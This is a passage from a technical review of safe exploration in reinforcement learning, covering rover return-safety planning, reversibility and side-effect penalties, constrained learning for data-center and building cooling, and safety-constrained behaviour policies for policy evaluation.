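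Planning then takes two steps. The rover first works out the return policy with the highest corrected chance of reaching home from each state. It then looks for the policy that explores the most while keeping the corrected chance of return at recall above δ. The first step is an ordinary Markov decision process and the second is a constrained one, and standard methods solve both efficiently. After each move the rover updates its belief and plans again, so it can enter an area that was off limits once it has seen a path out.

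This works only if the rover can learn about places it hasn't visited, either by seeing them or by inferring their properties from similar places nearby. The procedure also differs from the definition because each round of planning takes the rover's current position as home, so a safety level of 0.98 applies to each new plan and not to the mission as a whole.

### Grid worlds and Martian terrain

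The first tests used grids in which every square has a height from 1 to 5. The explorer can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. In one example, moving east would leave it with no way back if an unseen square had one particular height out of the five possible, so the move was safe with probability 0.8. With δ set to 1, the explorer did not move east, even though there was much more to discover in that direction, but it did when δ was low enough.

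On randomly generated grids, explorers with the safety constraint uncovered more of the map than explorers without it, which tended to drop into places they couldn't climb out of.

For the Martian test, Moldovan and Abbeel used a real area of 2 by 1 kilometers, divided into 20-meter squares. The simulated rover started with a height map made from orbit and measured nearby ground more precisely as it drove. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. They measured success by how much the map's entropy fell, meaning how much uncertainty about the heights the rover had removed.

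| Safety level δ | Reduction in map entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, and even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. A rover that checked its safety in the uncorrected average model did as badly as the unconstrained one, even with its safety level set at 0.98. At a safety level of 1, the rover could not explore at all.

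In the cooling plant example, a more dangerous behavior policy reduced the number of episodes needed. Here the most dangerous explorer learned the least, because a trapped rover stops collecting useful data. In the other three runs, the rover learned more as the permitted risk rose, so there was still a trade-off. A level of 0.70 allows a plan with a 30 percent chance of no return. Results from a single area are too few to show how often such a rover would be lost.

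The 2012 rover moves predictably once it knows the slope, but real wheels skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to uncertain motion. The robot starts inside a region where it can always stay safe, and estimates the danger of nearby states from its measurements. It adds a state to the region only if it can get there and back without any possible skid taking it somewhere dangerous. On a finite map, this ensures that the robot eventually returns if its danger estimates hold, which they do with high probability. The robot must know the probability of each skid in advance. When positions vary continuously, Shinde and colleagues no longer require a way back, because the sets of states become too hard to track. The robot then avoids dangerous places but may get stuck.

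### Learning a policy for the return

Exact planning is possible on a grid of 5,000 squares, but a robot arm or a walking robot has far too many states for it and often has no reliable model of its own movements. Most research hides the problem of getting back because a simulator resets everything after each attempt. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that these resets typically come every 100 to 1,000 steps. On a real robot, a person might have to step in every few minutes or even every few seconds.

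*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to restore the starting conditions afterward. The reset policy also learns a value for each action, which in the simplest case is the probability that it could still restore those conditions after the action. If the forward policy proposes an action whose value is too low, the reset policy takes over before the robot carries it out. A person has to step in only if the reset policy repeatedly fails.

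In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, this method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. With a simulated running robot on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward. In a small grid world, raising the threshold for taking over from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent without lengthening the training.

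Unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's planner, the reset policy gives no guarantee. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot still has to run into dangers to learn about them. Their method also counts every rescue as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

A learned way back is only as reliable as the recovery policy. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a method that trains the main policy to stay where recovery tends to work. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, whose recovery policy was unreliable, 91.3 percent of recoveries succeeded with the full method and 70.4 percent without one of its components. On two other robots, whose recovery policies were already reliable, the component barely changed the success rate but more than halved how often the robots needed recovery.

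### Learning which actions cannot be undone

An agent may be able to recognize an irreversible action without knowing how to reverse any action. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) do this using the order in which events occur. A transition that only ever happens in one direction, such as an egg breaking, is probably irreversible. They define an action's *degree of reversibility* as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the state in which the agent took it. To estimate it, they train a neural network on pairs of observations from past runs to predict which came first.

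The network's score for an action is the probability that the original state comes after the state the action leads to. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that an exact score is at least half the chance of return under the policy that produced the data. If the score is 0.05, for example, that policy had at most a 10 percent chance of getting back. Another policy might have a better chance. If a robot always drives from the kitchen to the hall and never back, the trip will look irreversible even though the door is open. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by using agents that keep changing their behavior and act partly at random.

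One version of the method penalizes actions with low scores, and another blocks them. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested blocking in Turf, a grid world where grass turns brown permanently when the agent steps on it. The agent learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass during training, though it learned more slowly than an agent without the block. The agent relied on a network already trained on the runs of a random policy. Those runs had to include spoiled grass for the network to learn from, so the damage happened earlier, in a simulator where it did no real harm. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where a player can get boxes permanently stuck, an agent with the penalty solved all 1,000 test levels.

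In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object that this method never undoes a bad step, and that a network trained on one agent's habits can mislabel actions. They instead count how often the agent gets back to a state within a fixed number of steps. If an action turns out much worse than expected, their system puts the agent back where it was. In a standard test beside a cliff, this reduced falls by more than 99.8 percent. But the system undoes a step by resetting the agent's state, which may be possible for a program with a backup but is not possible for a rover at the bottom of a crater.

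A person can also tell the agent which states are irreversible. Checking every state would take too long, so *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method that needs only a few checks per run. Once the agent is stuck, it stays stuck, so a person can check the middle state of a run, narrow the search to the half where the agent got stuck, and repeat until they find the exact point. For a run of 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 judgments. PAINT uses the judgments to penalize irreversible states and to train a classifier that recognizes them. In simulated tasks with objects, it needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

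PAINT asks for help when the classifier judges that the agent is already stuck, so nobody has to watch the robot all day, but the mug may already be on the floor by the time it calls someone. Plaut and colleagues' agent instead asks before it takes an unfamiliar action. In a maze experiment, PAINT took random actions after the classifier judged that it was stuck, to collect more examples of irreversible states. Xie and colleagues warn that the classifier can be wrong and that training it still takes thousands of judgments. They tested PAINT only in simulation.

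### When the rover gets back but the damage remains

The protection δ-safety gives depends on what the designer includes in the state. In the Mars experiment, a state is only a position on the map, so a rover could crush a rare rock formation, drive home and count as perfectly safe. Adding the rock's condition to the state would make that route count as unsafe. But if the state included everything, even leaving wheel tracks in the dust would count as a failure to return.

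Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, identify further problems with judging safety by whether the agent can return to its starting state. Under this test, breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one, because the first break already makes the starting state unreachable. The test can also give the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In their example, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a restaurant customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a penalty based on the starting state can lead the agent to take the dish off the belt.

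Their alternative, *relative reachability*, measures how many possibilities an action has closed off. Let R(x; s) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. The penalty compares the current state with a baseline, the state the world would otherwise be in:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

The agent's reward is the task reward minus d times a factor that the designer sets. The agent can then be justified in breaking eggs to make an omelette, but not in breaking a vase to shorten its walk slightly.

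Krakovna and colleagues use as their baseline what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest step. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. They also tried a baseline in which the agent had never acted. This gave the agent a reason to rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed, as would have happened without it.

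In another test, an agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it stays for good, or to the side, where the agent can still move it. Neither push can be exactly undone, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. A penalty for making the baseline state unreachable was therefore the same for both pushes, so the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner. With a relative reachability penalty, it took the longer route, because pushing the box into the corner makes more future positions unreachable.

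The measure still penalizes large amounts of damage too lightly. In a room of vases that are each either whole or broken, breaking the first puts half of all possible arrangements out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second removes half of the remaining arrangements and adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. The total penalty for breaking a hundred vases is about twice the penalty for breaking one, and an agent that has already broken several has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help if someone supplied the right weights.

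They also acknowledge that the exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grid worlds. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving safely.

Like other penalties, this one does not keep the agent safe during training. In the experiments, the agent at first acted entirely at random and became less random over 9,000 episodes. Moldovan and Abbeel's constraint applies from the first step, but in their experiments it protects only the rover.

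Shinde and colleagues come closer to protecting the surroundings during exploration. In one version of their method, a robot reaches across a table of unfamiliar bottles and must not tip any of them too far. It learns how each bottle responds to being pushed and moves only where it expects all of them to stay upright. But the bottles shift as the robot pushes past them, so a position that was safe may become unsafe. With several bottles on the table, the robot is therefore no longer guaranteed a safe way back.

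## Robots and cooling plants: learning under a limit on failures

Engineers who run industrial equipment usually know which settings are safe, so they can limit what a learner tries and take over if something goes wrong. They rarely require that the learner be able to recover from every state. Google has used this approach on real cooling systems and published both the restrictions and the savings.

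### Three hours of random fan speeds

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) let a learning system run the cooling on the server floor of a large data center. Dozens of units, each with a fan and a water valve, blew cold air toward the servers. Because heat can damage the servers, the system had to keep this air near a target temperature while using as little power and water as possible.

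At first, the system's model predicted that its actions would have no effect. To learn more, it changed every fan and valve at random every 30 seconds. Each setting had to stay within a range based on past records of safe operation, and it could move only a small distance at a time, because large jumps can wear out the hardware. The next setting was

u′ = max(u_min, min(u_max, u + v)),

where u is the current setting and v is a random number between −Δ and Δ. If the range was 30 to 70 percent and Δ was 5, for example, a fan at 68 percent could next run at anything from 63 to 70 percent.

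Exploration took three hours, whereas engineers typically need weeks to set up and test the cooling on a new floor. The system then planned ahead using the model it had learned. It carried out only the first step of each plan and replanned every 30 seconds, so errors in the model had little time to build up.

Those three hours were more useful than a week of records from the old controllers, even though the records contained 56 times as much data. The old controllers kept conditions so steady that their records rarely showed what happens when a fan or valve changes. The controller trained on random exploration averaged 110.2 on the researchers' measure of power and water use, where lower is better, and the one trained on old records averaged 117.9. Another controller, which also learned for three hours but always chose the settings that looked best at the time, scored 140.4.

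Lazic and colleagues estimate that their approach could save about 9 percent of the floor's cooling costs, but they tested each controller for only about a day and say a precise figure would need longer trials. The safety limits applied to the fans and valves, not to the temperature. The method therefore depends on how well past conditions match present ones. A fan speed that was safe last winter may be too low when the servers work harder or the cooling water arrives warmer.

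### Handing over the controls

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind also worked on the wider cooling system. In 2016 they built software that recommended settings, which the operators then applied by hand. The operators found this too much work. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a new version controlled the cooling directly in several data centers.

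Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and looks for the one that will save the most energy within a set of safety limits. It rejects actions whose effects it can't predict with confidence. The data center's own control system then checks the chosen action against a separate set of limits. If the software breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and operators can take over at any time.

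The software improved cooling efficiency by 12 percent at launch and by about 30 percent nine months later. Google had restricted it to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. The software was still adjusting Google's data centers in July 2022, according to The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate world?* (2022), and Google had begun to offer a similar service to its cloud customers.

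### Live trials in commercial buildings

Demand for cooling changes more in a commercial building than in a data center, because people come and go. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two such sites with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. One site was a university campus, and the other was a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The researchers had no accurate simulator, so their system, BCOOLER, had to learn on the real equipment. It made a decision every five minutes, which gave it only about 300 examples a day.

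BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. It could always obey a constraint on an action, such as a minimum water temperature setting, by never choosing an action that broke it. A sensor reading, however, depends on how the equipment responds, so BCOOLER had to predict it. Ten neural networks with different random starting points each made a prediction for the next 15 minutes. If they disagreed, the action was probably unfamiliar. BCOOLER considered an action only if

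average prediction + disagreement ≤ limit,

with disagreement measured as the standard deviation of the ten predictions. If the limit was 45°F and the average prediction was 44°F, an action passed with a disagreement of 0.5 degrees but failed with one of 1.5 degrees.

BCOOLER applied these checks to as many as 100,000 possible actions at a time. In 95 percent of its decisions, it took the action with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for disagreement. In the other 5 percent, about 14 decisions a day, it explored by counting disagreement in an action's favor, but it still chose only from actions that had passed the checks.

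The old rule-based controller took over if no action passed or if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. Staff on either side could also switch BCOOLER off, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

The trials lasted three months at each site, with BCOOLER and the old controller running the cooling on alternate days. After adjustment for weather and cooling demand, BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the other site. It kept the sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Luo and colleagues say that no method could guarantee that future readings would stay within their limits.

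BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a sensor error. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 degrees higher than the one in the main pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 45°F. BCOOLER therefore set the chiller to 47°F, which saved energy and respected the limit as long as the main pipe's sensor was accurate. If that sensor had been the faulty one, the same setting would have sent out water that was too warm while the reading stayed within the limit.

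*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The survey doesn't count Google's own data centers as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because their controller may rely on prediction and planning alone. But Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe BCOOLER's core reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one used in those data centers.

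Other results are hard to compare. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 percent in a working data center from a system trained on existing records. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures may be of little use to operators for predicting savings at their own sites. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

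### Safe at the end or safe throughout

A promise to keep harm below a limit can apply to the final policy or to every policy that runs during training. Suppose a plant may overheat once a day on average, and a controller trains for 100 days with a new policy each day. If it overheats the plant ten times a day for 99 days and once on the last day, its final policy meets the limit, but only after 991 overheatings. If every policy had met the limit, the expected total would have been at most 100. For a limit d and N policies, the two promises are

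final policy only: J^c(π_N) ≤ d;

throughout training: J^c(π_n) ≤ d for every n from 1 to N.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that aims to keep roughly within a cost limit throughout training, but mainly achieves this for the final policy. The method improves a policy in small steps. After running the current policy, it estimates how small changes would affect reward and cost, then makes the one expected to gain the most reward within the cost limit. If the current policy is already over the limit, it tries to lower the cost first.

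Achiam and colleagues prove that each new policy nearly satisfies the limit, but "nearly" can allow a lot of harm. Their bound is

J^c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2η) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)².

Here η limits the size of each change, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. ε is the largest expected effect on cost, in any state, of switching to the new policy's action. With η at 0.01, γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, the bound allows the new policy to exceed the cost limit by up to 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules nothing out.

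Policies usually do much better than this worst case. But an untrained policy may start far above the limit, and the method learns how harmful a policy is by running it. *ActSafe* (Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) lists constrained policy optimization among methods that do not ensure safety during learning. When Ray and colleagues tested it in Safety Gym, it failed to fully meet the limit in almost every environment. They blamed errors in the method's approximations.

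### Counting failures during training

The most direct way to prevent failures during training is to have a person watch and block dangerous actions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with Atari games in *Trial without Error*. A person watched the learner for about four hours and blocked actions that the researchers had defined as catastrophic, such as shooting its own shields in Space Invaders. The researchers then trained a classifier on the person's decisions, and the classifier took over the blocking.

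When catastrophes were simple to recognize, the method prevented all of them without slowing the learning. When they were more complex, the learner found situations that the classifier misjudged, and some catastrophes still happened. Saunders and colleagues also concluded that the method would need too much human labor in harder environments. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 10,000 steps and the classifier needs 1,000 examples, someone has to watch 10 million steps, which would take 185 hours at 15 steps a second.

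Safety Gym made it easier to compare failures during training, but its standard limit on them was high. Ray and colleagues allowed 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and trained the simpler robots for 10 million steps. A learner that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would take 250,000 unsafe steps, more than most real robots could withstand, although they do no damage in a simulator.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner with a second network, the critic, which estimates how likely each action is to lead to failure. The critic is trained to overestimate this likelihood. If the estimate for an action is above a threshold, the learner picks another action. In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, this method led to significantly fewer failures than earlier ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove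 an upper bound on the probability of failure at each stage of training. Some failures still have to happen, because the critic learns from them.

Later in 2021, Yuping Luo and Tengyu Ma reported no violations in *Learning Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function that marks out a region of states. The region contains no unsafe states and the policy never leads out of it, so a system that starts inside stays safe. Their method starts with a safe policy that achieves almost nothing, then learns a model of the system, a certificate and a better policy together.

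Luo and Ma tested their method only on simple simulated systems with two to four state variables, such as a pendulum. Earlier methods needed hundreds of violations to reach a decent reward on these tasks. The certificate protects the real system only if the learned model's error estimates are correct.

### Starting from a safe policy

More recent methods extend this idea to harder tasks. ActSafe, developed by Yarden As and colleagues, starts with a set of policies known to meet the cost limit. It assumes that training runs in episodes with resets and that similar actions have similar effects on the equipment. The researchers say that ensuring safety without any prior knowledge is unrealistic.

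Like UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm that could walk into traps, ActSafe considers every model that fits the data so far. But it judges danger by the worst of them, and may run a policy only if

highest expected cost under any of these models ≤ d.

ActSafe runs the permitted policy whose effects are most uncertain. The new data rule out some of the models, so ActSafe may find that more policies are safe and add them to the permitted set. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches from reducing uncertainty to seeking the highest reward.

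With high probability, every policy that ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the limit. After enough episodes, it also finds a policy close to the best one it can reach by expanding the permitted set. The number of episodes the proof requires can be very large because it depends on the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that part of the bound by 64.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without any safety violations. A version that planned with its average model instead of allowing for the worst one broke the safety limits but eventually earned a higher reward.

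For robots that see through a camera, the researchers used neural networks, which start with no information about danger. They therefore allowed a warm-up of 200,000 steps with no safety requirement, assuming this could take place in a controlled setting. The warm-up would take less than an hour for a robot that makes 60 decisions a second, but almost two years for a cooling plant that acts every five minutes. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the limits much less than the other methods, including constrained policy optimization. All of these tests took place in simulation.

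Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, tested a related method, SOOPER, on a real machine. It needs one cautious policy to fall back on, which can come from a simulator or from existing data. This policy may earn little reward, but from every state it must be at least as safe as the best policy that meets the limit. Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

cost so far + estimated future cost < d.

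The future cost is a deliberately high estimate of the total cost if SOOPER took the action and then switched to the cautious policy, with later costs discounted. If the limit is 5 and the cost so far is 2, SOOPER can take an action with an estimated future cost of 2. If the estimate is 3.5, the cautious policy chooses the action instead.

SOOPER tries out riskier behavior inside a learned model. A practice run in the model ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in, and the learner gets a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from then on. This encourages the learner to find safe behavior that earns more than the cautious policy.

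Under assumptions similar to ActSafe's, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability. Its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. ActSafe has no comparable guarantee about reward during exploration and may collect very little reward until exploration ends.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy came from a simulator with slightly different physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five. They then used it to train a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five training runs, the car stayed within the limit on average throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

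Checking a policy exactly against every plausible model is usually too difficult. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that samples a limited number of models and requires the policy to meet the safety constraints in all of them. It explores by constraining the uncertainty in its models, so it doesn't need a separate exploration bonus. If the equipment meets certain regularity conditions, the method is safe throughout training with high probability and finds a near-optimal policy from a finite amount of data. It explored safely in simulation and on a real robot.

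A small sample of models can miss the dangerous ones. If a policy breaks the limit in 5 percent of the plausible models, ten independent draws have a 60 percent chance of missing all of them. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes about 90 draws.

### When expected cost hides a disaster

ActSafe and SOOPER both limit expected cost, a kind of constraint that Brunke and colleagues put in their weakest group. Such a limit treats a certain loss of 1 in each episode the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000. But over a year of daily episodes, a single plant would lose 365 in the first case, while in the second it would have a 69 percent chance of losing nothing and a 31 percent chance of losing 1,000 or more.

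A designer could give the rare loss a cost higher than 1,000, but would then have to decide how much higher. Ray and colleagues found the same difficulty with penalties. Luo and colleagues also tried penalizing violations in their buildings and found it very hard to choose the values.

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticize expected cost for treating rare, severe events the same as frequent, mild ones. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, averaged over episodes. A robot that touches a hazard ten times and moves away each time scores 1, while one that stays in the hazard for ten steps scores 10, although the total cost is the same.

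Another approach is to limit conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) developed algorithms for this in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. The table compares the measures in four simple cases.

| What happens | Expected cost | Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes | Average longest run of unsafe steps |
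|---|---|---|---|
| One step costing 1 in every episode | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One step costing 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Ten separate steps costing 1 each in every episode | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten steps in a row costing 1 each in every episode | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The measure proposed by Eckel and colleagues identifies the robot that stays in danger, but it ranks the case with a rare disaster as the safest. Conditional value at risk detects the rare disaster but doesn't distinguish ten brief mistakes from one long one. A designer worried about both prolonged danger and rare disasters would need more than one limit.

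Even a limit on the worst episodes works only if the learner knows that the disaster is possible. If the disaster happens on average once in 1,000 episodes, there is a 37 percent chance that it won't happen in the first 1,000, and the data would then show no harm from the policy. Estimating the risk from experience alone means running the policy until the disaster happens, probably several times.

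### Learning about danger without accidents

To avoid learning about danger from accidents, a learner needs another source of information. BCOOLER relied mostly on the knowledge of facility managers, who could easily tell whether a particular situation was unacceptable but had never had to list all such situations in advance. Some of their constraints conflicted, leaving no allowed action. Others ruled out actions that the old controller was already taking. Luo and colleagues had to work through these problems with Trane and relax some of the constraints.

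The managers' knowledge also shaped the learning. The old controller had kept many settings the same, so the neural networks first learned to ignore the effects of actions. To catch this, the researchers tested each new version against a few dozen relationships that experts knew and the data confirmed, such as the extra energy needed to run two chillers when one is enough. They also wrote rules for how many chillers to run, because a chiller couldn't switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

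A learner can fail in a simulator without causing damage. But a policy that is safe in the simulator may be dangerous on the real machine, so someone has to know how much the two can differ. Existing records have a similar limitation, and collecting them may already have caused harm. In one experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy on 2 million recorded steps from a simulated robot. Collecting the same data from a real robot would require running it for 2 million steps before training the policy.

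People can also supervise the learner as it runs, as Google's operators do. Plaut and colleagues' mentor algorithms are designed to reduce this supervision by limiting requests for help to unfamiliar situations. The building trials required much more human work than answering such requests. Luo and colleagues found no ready-made algorithm that worked without major changes, and they say that large-scale use will depend on greatly reducing the engineering work needed for each new building.

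## Choosing which policy to run when testing another

Safe learning methods limit how a policy may change and what it may try. When people only want to measure how good a finished policy is, they can also choose which policy to run. Running the policy being tested, called the target policy, often gives a poor sample. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Behaviour Policy Optimization*, give the example of estimating how often a number drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4. Only about one draw in 32,000 does, so simple counting takes a very long time. Drawing from a wider distribution produces many more values above 4, and an importance weight on each one corrects the estimate.

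When the rare event is an accident, as in the cooling plant, sampling it more often means causing more accidents.

### One harmful action out of two

Suppose the target policy picks action A or action B with probability 0.5 each. A always pays 1 and B always pays 3, so the policy is worth 2. Only B does harm, 1 unit each time. If the behavior policy picks B with probability b, then

variance per run = 0.25/(1 − b) + 2.25/b − 4;

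harm per run = b.

The table shows what it would take to measure the target policy's value with a standard error of 0.05.

| Probability of picking B | Variance per run | Runs needed | Harm per run | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the target policy itself) | 1 | 400 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | 150 | 0.6 | 90 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the behavior policy picks B with probability 0.75, a single run gives the exact answer, 2. When the run picks A, the estimate is the reward of 1 times a weight of 0.5/0.25, which is 2. When it picks B, the estimate is the reward of 3 times a weight of 0.5/0.75, which is also 2. Goodall and colleagues note that the variance can reach zero in this way when all the rewards have the same sign. In the cooling plant example, the rewards were 10 and −60, so even the best behavior policy had a variance of 216.

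Suppose the engineers allow no more harm per run than the target policy causes. The behavior policy can then pick B at most half the time. Because the variance keeps falling as b rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the best permitted choice is to run the target policy itself. If the engineers allow 20 percent more harm per run, b can rise to 0.6, and the total harm falls by 55 percent.

The example exaggerates the gain, because an engineer who knew the rewards exactly wouldn't need a test. Real rewards also vary from run to run. If each reward had random noise with a variance of 1, picking B with probability 0.6 would reduce the total harm by only 15 percent. The estimate's variance, and so the number of runs needed, would be lowest when B is picked with probability of about 0.69, but the total harm would be lowest at about 0.65.

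With noisy rewards, the variance is lowest when the behavior policy picks each action in proportion to

target policy's probability × √(average reward² + noise variance).

Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, print this rule without the square root, but their variance formula requires it. Without the root, the rule would give B a probability of 0.9 in the noise-free example, and the variance would be 1, no better than running the target policy.

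### When both costs fall together

If A does the harm instead of B, reducing variance no longer conflicts with limiting harm. Picking B with probability 0.75 still brings the variance to zero, and it halves the harm per run from 0.5 to 0.25. This choice meets even a limit that allows no extra harm. With the same random noise as before, the lowest-variance policy would reduce the total harm by about 62 percent.

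*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes a streaming service that wants to evaluate a new recommendation system, the target policy. The reward is 1 if a user plays the recommended item and 0 otherwise. If the service knows how likely users are to play each item, the behavior policy with the lowest error recommends each item in proportion to the target policy's probability of recommending it times the square root of the probability that users play it.

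Suppose the target policy recommends two songs equally often, and users play the first 10 percent of the time and the second 40 percent of the time. The best behavior policy recommends the second song two-thirds of the time. This reduces the variance by 13 percent, and users play 30 percent of the recommended songs instead of 25 percent. Douglas and colleagues prove more generally that, under these conditions, the best behavior policy earns more reward than the target policy. In one of their simulations with 10,000 items, 1,000 observations from a policy that favored promising items were as useful as 100,000 from a policy that picked at random.

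The two costs fall together here because the only harm is an unwanted recommendation, which is the same as a low reward. A popular item that harmed its users would reverse the result, because the behavior policy would recommend it more often.

### From one decision to many

Per-decision importance sampling is a standard remedy for the enormous weights that build up over a long episode. It weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point. For example, a pump setting at noon can't affect the electricity saved at 9 a.m., so its weight doesn't apply to the 9 a.m. reward.

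A behavior policy for a longer episode also has to take account of what an action leads to. An action may earn little itself but lead to states where the later rewards vary widely. ODI, short for "offline data informed", is the method from *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*. It picks each action in proportion to the target policy's probability times √q̂, where

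q̂ = (expected return after the action)² + variance due to the next state + expected variance of everything after that.

ODI assumes that the target policy takes over after the current step. This assumption simplifies the calculation, so engineers can estimate q̂ from existing records without a model of the environment.

By chance, any finite set of runs contains too many of some actions and too few of others, compared with the target policy's probabilities. Robust on-policy sampling (ROS), from 2022, shifts the behavior policy toward the undersampled actions and doesn't use importance weights. Neither ODI nor ROS accounts for harm.

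### Adding a limit on harm

Chen, Liu and Zhang designed Safety-Constrained Optimal Policy Evaluation, or SCOPE, to do so. With π for the target policy and μ for the behavior policy, the problem is to find the μ that minimizes the variance of the estimate subject to

J^c(μ) ≤ (1 + ε) × J^c(π).

The tolerance ε is the extra harm per episode that the engineers will accept. At ε = 0, the behavior policy may do no more expected harm per episode than the target policy.

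For a single decision, the variance is the average squared weighted reward minus the square of the true value. The true value doesn't depend on μ, so only the first part matters. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, the problem becomes

minimize Σ π(a)² × r(a)² / μ(a)

subject to Σ μ(a) × c(a) ≤ (1 + ε) × Σ π(a) × c(a).

This is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it without getting stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the solution has the form

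μ(a) = π(a) × |r(a)| / √(κ + λ × c(a)).

The number κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the limit has no effect, λ is zero and this is the ordinary lowest-variance rule. Otherwise λ is positive, and the behavior policy picks harmful actions less often than that rule would. In the two-action example with 20 percent extra harm allowed, κ is about 1.56 and λ about 4.69, which gives a probability of 0.6 for B.

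SCOPE may also skip an action if its expected return is zero, because leaving it out doesn't change the average. Chen and colleagues include policies that do this in their search, although the usual condition for an unbiased estimate would exclude them. SCOPE therefore never has to take a harmful action that contributes nothing to the target policy's value.

For a sequence of decisions, SCOPE starts with the last one and works backward. At the last step, it solves the single-decision problem in every state. It then moves back one step and replaces the squared reward with an "extended reward":

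r̃(s, a) = q(s, a)² + ν(s, a) + expected variance of the rest of the estimate.

Here q(s, a) is the target policy's expected return after action a in state s, and ν(s, a) is the variance due to which state comes next. The last term resembles the one in ODI, but SCOPE calculates it for the behavior policy it has already chosen for the later steps. It then solves the single-decision problem again with r̃ in place of the squared reward, and repeats this until it reaches the first step. The limit applies separately at each step and in each state:

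expected remaining harm under μ ≤ (1 + ε) × expected remaining harm under π.

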